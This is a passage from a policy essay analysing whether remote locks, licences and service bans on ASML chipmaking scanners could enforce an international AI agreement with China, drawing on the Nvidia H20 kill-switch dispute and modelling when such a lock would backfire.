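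The Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* rejects destroying the fabs to deter an invasion, but suggests that Taiwan could answer China's smaller provocations by quietly delaying investment or chip exports while denying it. Under an AI agreement, a late licence with a vague excuse would be ruinous, because a compliant state needs to be able to tell an administrative fault from a hidden punishment. The office issuing licences would therefore have to publish its decisions and explain every delay.

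Reserve licences would be more convincing than promises. If a neutral country held three months' worth for each fab and had to release them after an unexplained delay, a fab could keep running for three months after a wrongful shutdown. But a withdrawing state that obtained the reserve could make another 60,000 wafers at the rate assumed above. The members could let the reserve lapse as soon as a state gave notice, but this would protect them only if the neutral country resisted pressure to release the licences. They could be more generous with parts, by guaranteeing prompt delivery in normal times without letting the fab build up a stockpile.

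### Threats used up in peacetime

A service ban imposed before any agreement exists, such as the one in the original MATCH Act, leaves less to threaten later. A fab that has already lost a vendor's service has lost it whether the state leaves or stays, so for that part of the loss, p and q in the formula are both 1 and their difference is zero. Washington can no longer threaten to withdraw American toolmakers' engineers from China's advanced fabs, because it has already done so, though it can still offer to send them back. The help of ASML and Tokyo Electron is the main thing members of a future agreement could still threaten to withdraw.

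A threat can be more believable if the president cannot withdraw it. ChinaTalk's analyst notes that an administration can tell Chinese negotiators that Congress has decided and nothing can be done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded similarly to objections about another law, saying he was happy to refer them to Congress. But a ban that applies whatever China does gives China no reason to change course. Congress could instead make the ban take effect automatically when a state gives notice that it is leaving an agreement. The Netherlands and Japan would need matching laws.

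Supporters of an immediate ban can reply that the threat weakens while the members wait, because each further year of service gives Chinese fabs time to collect parts and train engineers, which shrinks C. A ban now would start wearing down China's fleet before China was fully prepared. If no AI agreement is likely for years, or if China would leave one regardless, that may be worth more than a threat that never gets used. But if an agreement is close, the members would do better to keep ASML's engineers in Chinese fabs, limit the stocks of spare parts there, and write down in advance exactly what would cause the engineers to be withdrawn.

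## Whether the threat speeds up rival toolmaking

A government that feared a switch that a foreign government could use to disable its scanners could build scanners without one, or buy them from another country. If the threat of disablement made China do this sooner, the threat might work as a deterrent for some years but then leave the members of an AI agreement with less leverage over Chinese fabs than if they had never made the threat. The threat's effect on Chinese toolmaking is hard to measure because China has been trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools for decades, for several other reasons.

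### Nvidia's H20 chip

The closest case so far involves the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States restricted exports of better chips in 2023. The US government banned the H20 too in April 2025. In May, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, Senator Tom Cotton proposed a law requiring export-controlled AI chips to include a way to confirm their location. The government lifted the H20 ban in July.

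On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and supply proof. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claimed that unnamed American experts had disclosed that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports that the summons concerned "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 itself, but the regulator's statement gave no evidence of any.

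The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The company added in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should never have kill switches, which it compared to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, and argued that the mere existence of such access had undermined users' confidence.

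Chinese authorities did discourage purchases, but they seem to have started doing so before the summons. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on 15 July that America wanted to sell China enough chips to keep its developers addicted to American technology. Notebookcheck, a technology site relaying press reports, writes that senior officials found this insulting and that within a week the regulator had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the freeze was to last until the government finished a security review, and companies that ignored it risked large fines. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports the warnings were strongest for government and national-security work.

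The state planning agency then asked firms not to buy anything from Nvidia. In September, Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that the regulator had told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip, and to cancel their orders. Several had expected to buy tens of thousands. In January 2026, officials reportedly asked some companies to halt orders for the more powerful H200, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that Beijing would soon require them to buy Chinese AI chips.

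Fear of a kill switch can explain only part of this. The warnings were strongest where a shutdown would do the most harm, which suggests that some of the worry was genuine. But the planning agency had wanted self-reliance in chips for years, and Lutnick's remarks gave it an opportunity to push for it. Chinese companies had also tested chips from Huawei and Cambricon, which offered replacements during the April ban, and the technology site Fudzilla reported that the companies were rethinking how much they needed Nvidia. The ban had given them a reason to look for other suppliers whether or not the H20 had a kill switch.

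ByteDance and Alibaba had long argued that they couldn't keep up without Nvidia, so the push to use domestic chips came mainly from the government, which could push because those chips could replace Nvidia's for some tasks. But Chinese fabs have no good substitute for ASML's immersion scanners. They kept buying them after Bloomberg reported the remote shutoff in May 2024, and took most of those that ASML sold that year. This is a weak test of whether the threat puts buyers off, since the story concerned EUV machines and fabs had placed some of the orders before it appeared. Even so, China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2026, nine percentage points more than in the quarter before, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

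### How suspicion alone can harm a vendor

A vendor can't easily prove that its machine has no hidden switch. Nobody outside the company can check all of a scanner's software, and a company that had hidden a switch would also deny it. Buyers therefore have to act on their estimate of how likely a switch is.

At the thousand euros a minute assumed earlier, a scanner left idle for 90 days would cost its owner about €130 million, more than the price of a new one. A buyer who saw a 5 per cent chance of this during the scanner's life would pay up to €6.5 million extra for an identical machine without the risk. The same buyer would not accept a machine that printed a third as many wafers to avoid it. Suspicion that a vendor's machines could be disabled should therefore hurt its sales most where a rival's product is already nearly as good.

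A Dutch book published in 2025 by Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc gave Chinese customers a new reason for suspicion. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, they allege that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears in China" after it was caught breaking an informal agreement to limit sales of DUV machines. Both had reported for Bloomberg, and Koc headed its Netherlands bureau when it published the shutoff story. Scribe is due to publish an English edition, *The Machine and the Microchip*, in January 2027.

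In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". It also denied knowingly breaking any agreement with a government, and said it had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate.

Although the allegation concerns only passing on information, a fab manager who believed it would worry about the service connection, which a shutdown command might also use. The manager might disconnect the scanners, hold back updates, or give a Chinese toolmaker more time on the production line. ASML would lose business and influence in each case, even if the book is wrong.

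ASML's lobbying may make this worse. Christophe Fouquet, its chief executive, appeared with an American under-secretary of state at an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026. He argued that ASML knows the condition of its machines in China because it services them, and that it would lose "control" over them if it left. The argument made sense for an American official, but 王 (2026) reported it in Chinese for the news site Guancha, in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, and some readers there may have found it worrying.

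The US government, by contrast, suspects ASML of helping China get EUV equipment, according to The Next Web. So a vendor can evidently lose the trust of both sides even if neither has proved its suspicions.

### ASML's case against a service ban

ASML has argued for years that restrictions would create competitors. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, was warning that a clampdown could push Beijing to develop its own advanced machines. In May 2026 Fouquet compared China to someone left in a desert without food, who would quickly learn to make a garden. "It's a matter of survival," he told Reuters, as quoted by Global Times. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made the same argument about the MATCH Act in October.

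At the Semafor event, Fouquet advised against both supplying technology too quickly and refusing it outright, because customers who are refused speed up their own research. He said that as soon as ASML left a Chinese fab, someone else would service the machines under another brand, as had already happened with some competitors' equipment in fabs that were still running. He also said Chinese fabs would build up their own maintenance skills, which they would keep even if the policy later changed.

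These claims conflict slightly. If someone else could take over at once, much of the skill must already exist, and a ban would not create it. A weaker version is more plausible: the first replacements would do the routine work, struggle with the rest, and improve over several years because they had to. This is a good argument that a ban would build servicing skills, but a much poorer one that it would help anyone build scanners, since a company can learn to change a laser chamber without learning to make a projection lens.

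ASML also has a lot of money at stake, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. Bank of America has estimated that a complete ban on selling and servicing immersion machines there would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 per cent, according to 虎嗅网. In 2023 an analyst at Société Générale said Wennink just wanted more customers to buy the company's equipment. ASML made much the same argument then as it makes now against a much harsher proposal, and it would presumably make it against any restriction. The argument may still be right, but the fact that ASML makes it is not strong evidence.

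The usual reply is that China would do all this anyway, and that a threat can't make it try harder if it is already trying as hard as it can. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market, IO+ reports. ChinaTalk's analyst also thinks the argument that controls speed up Chinese toolmaking is weak.

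### Signs of a response in China

Beijing's effort to build its own chipmaking tools began before the export controls that ASML complains about. The scanner maker SMEE dates from 2002. China created its main state chip fund in 2014, according to an article published by CSET. That same year, a former ASML employee founded both XTAL, the start-up that took ASML's software, and a sister company in a government-funded industrial zone in Beijing. ASML's lawyer alleged in court that the former employee founded them at the direction of a Chinese businessman with close ties to the Communist Party.

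But the effort could still grow. The state fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in a second in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. The second came after the American bans on Fujian Jinhua and the telecoms company ZTE, and the third after the controls of October 2022. The fund would have needed new money eventually anyway, so the timing is at most weak evidence that the American measures prompted the later rounds.

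Chinese chipmakers have also tried less hard than their government to replace foreign tools. A toolmaker needs customers who will run its machines on real production lines, put up with the faults and send back the data. Fabs earn more with proven foreign tools, so they tend to refuse. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, with some flexibility for advanced lines where no adequate Chinese tool existed. Beijing would hardly need such a rule if fabs were already buying all the Chinese tools they could use. A believable threat to disable foreign lithography machines would also push fabs toward Chinese tools, perhaps harder than the quota does, because fabs can meet the quota by buying Chinese cleaning machines and furnaces instead of lithography machines.

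Naura, China's largest toolmaker, sells mainly etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. As a rough test, the table compares its yearly revenue growth, from its annual reports, with growth in spending in China on all chipmaking tools, domestic and imported, as counted by the industry body SEMI.

| Year | Naura's revenue | All tool spending in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +60% | +58% |
| 2022 | +52% | −5% |
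| 2023 | +50% | +29% |
| 2024 | +35% | +35% |

The October 2022 controls don't appear to have sharply sped up the move to Chinese tools. If they had, the Chinese toolmaker Naura should have outgrown the market in 2023 and 2024. Its biggest gain relative to the market came in 2022, mostly before the controls, and by 2024 it was only keeping pace. Chinese fabs seem to have responded first by buying foreign tools while they still could. They bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+.

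The test is limited because it covers only one company, Naura, and because a fab may take years to approve a new tool, so some of the response may not show up until later. Another limit is that American pressure began before 2022. The United States put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, which gave every Chinese fab reason to worry about its access to foreign tools.

Etching and deposition should also be considered separately from lithography. ChinaTalk's analyst judges Chinese tools for both steps to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may be slower, and expects the MATCH Act to speed up their use more than that of Chinese scanners. China was competitive in etching years before 2022, when American makers of etching and deposition tools stopped serving its advanced fabs while ASML stayed, so the dates don't support the idea that the American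 withdrawal made Chinese etchers good. In 2015 the US Commerce Department dropped its export controls on an important class of etching machine because a Chinese company could already supply comparable ones in quantity.

A fab worried about remote disablement cannot yet switch to Chinese lithography machines, because Chinese immersion scanners are not ready for production. EUV is the best evidence for Fouquet's claim that cutting off China's supply pushes it to build its own tools. After the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019, China had no legal way to get an EUV machine, and the Shenzhen prototype followed. But China has not yet produced a usable EUV scanner, even though it was completely cut off.

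My guess is that a believable threat would speed up the development of independent servicing, spare parts and replacement control computers by some years, but that of complete scanners by much less. Chinese scanner makers already have money and political backing. They mainly need more time on production lines, and the threat could help them get some.

### A longer breakout now, a shorter one later

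Even a modest speed-up would eventually matter, because a foreign vendor can't lock a Chinese scanner or withdraw service from it. In the earlier model, fabs able to make 240,000 advanced wafers in a year made 94,000 after a six-month lock and the loss of service, and 152,000 after the loss of service alone. Let d be the share of advanced capacity that runs on Chinese scanners when the state withdraws, and d₀ the share it would have reached if nobody had threatened a lock. First-year output is then

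with the lock: 240,000d + 94,000(1 − d)

without it: 240,000d₀ + 152,000(1 − d₀)

Setting the two equal shows that the lock backfires, leaving China with more wafers than it would otherwise have had, once

d > 0.40 + 0.60d₀

If China would have reached 20 per cent anyway, the threat leaves the members worse off only if it pushes the share above 52 per cent.

Suppose Chinese scanners start with no share of advanced capacity and would gain 5 percentage points a year without a threat. The next table shows how long the lock would take to backfire under three guesses about how much the threat speeds up that growth.

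| Yearly gain under threat | Years until the lock backfires |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 13 |
| 8 points | 8 |
| 10 points | 6 |

Whether eight years is long enough depends on the agreement. The AI Futures Project's plan runs until 2040. If a lock took effect in 2027, then on the middle guess it would help that plan until 2035 and harm it for the last five years. The later harm would hardly matter for an agreement meant to get through a dangerous three or four years.

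The table probably overstates the lock's effect, because it assumes that the state spreads its scanners evenly over all its advanced production. A state in a hurry would put its Chinese scanners on AI chips. By the earlier rough estimates, 10 to 15 ASML machines could print 20,000 advanced wafers a month, and 20 Chinese machines might match about six ASML machines. At the 20 machines a year planned for 2027, two or three years of production would be enough to run the AI lines without ASML machines, provided the Chinese machines' overlay was good enough for multi-patterning, which no one outside China knows. If it was, the lock would lose most of its power to deny the state AI chips, though it would still hurt the rest of the economy.

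The model holds the number of fabs fixed because a state that depends on ASML can't equip new ones. But a state with its own scanner makers could keep adding capacity after withdrawing, as long as it could also build the other tools. Its capacity then wouldn't decline as the members expected.

The members can slow rival toolmaking by keeping supply reliable. A fab that has received parts and licences promptly for ten years has less reason to spend money on a worse domestic machine, even if the lock could in theory disable the machines it has. Fouquet's middle course of supplying customers enough to keep them dependent fits an expiring licence better than a service ban. A ban makes fabs start learning to do without ASML immediately, whereas a licence that ASML reliably renews gives them only the risk of a cutoff that may never happen as a reason to leave. Beijing would still remember, though,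 that Lutnick had described American chip sales in much the same terms as Fouquet's approach.

### An agreement that covers every toolmaker

An agreement could require the same lock on every advanced scanner, whoever builds it. A Chinese fab would then gain no reliability by switching from ASML to a Chinese supplier, since that supplier's machines would stop in the same circumstances. Fabs elsewhere would also have no reason to avoid ASML because of the lock, and no toolmaker could advertise scanners without one.

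This would mostly remove the commercial incentive, but it would not solve the problem of withdrawal. If China left the agreement, the companies that built its scanners would be on its own soil, with the source code, the circuit diagrams and the factory that made the boards. The government could order them to ship replacement boards without the lock. Work that might take an outside team six months on an ASML machine could take the manufacturer a few days. Withdrawing service would achieve nothing. A licence processor supplied by the other bloc, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for AI chips, would be harder to copy, but a manufacturer that designed the rest of the scanner would know how to make it run without one.

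A rule for all toolmakers would therefore have to limit how many domestic scanners a state could build or install. That limit would be easy to check while the numbers are small. Inspectors could count 20 large machines a year as they left the factory and require each new one to replace an old one. The limit would also need to cover the most important modules, or a state could stockpile lenses and wafer stages and assemble the scanners after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty controls transfers of chipmaking equipment between countries, which might not cover a scanner that a Chinese company built and sold at home.

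China would have to hold back an industry it has supported for more than twenty years and keep depending on a Dutch company. It might agree in return for guaranteed supplies of immersion scanners and parts, and equally strict limits on American fabs. But it would want the guarantee to survive a change of government in Washington.

American policy is currently moving the other way. According to 虎嗅网, the MATCH Act could restrict facilities of Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. Cutting these companies off from foreign parts might slow them for a few years, which would keep a lock on ASML's machines useful for longer. It would also give them a strong reason to replace the foreign parts in their own tools, and those parts are the only leverage anyone outside China could still have over a Chinese scanner.
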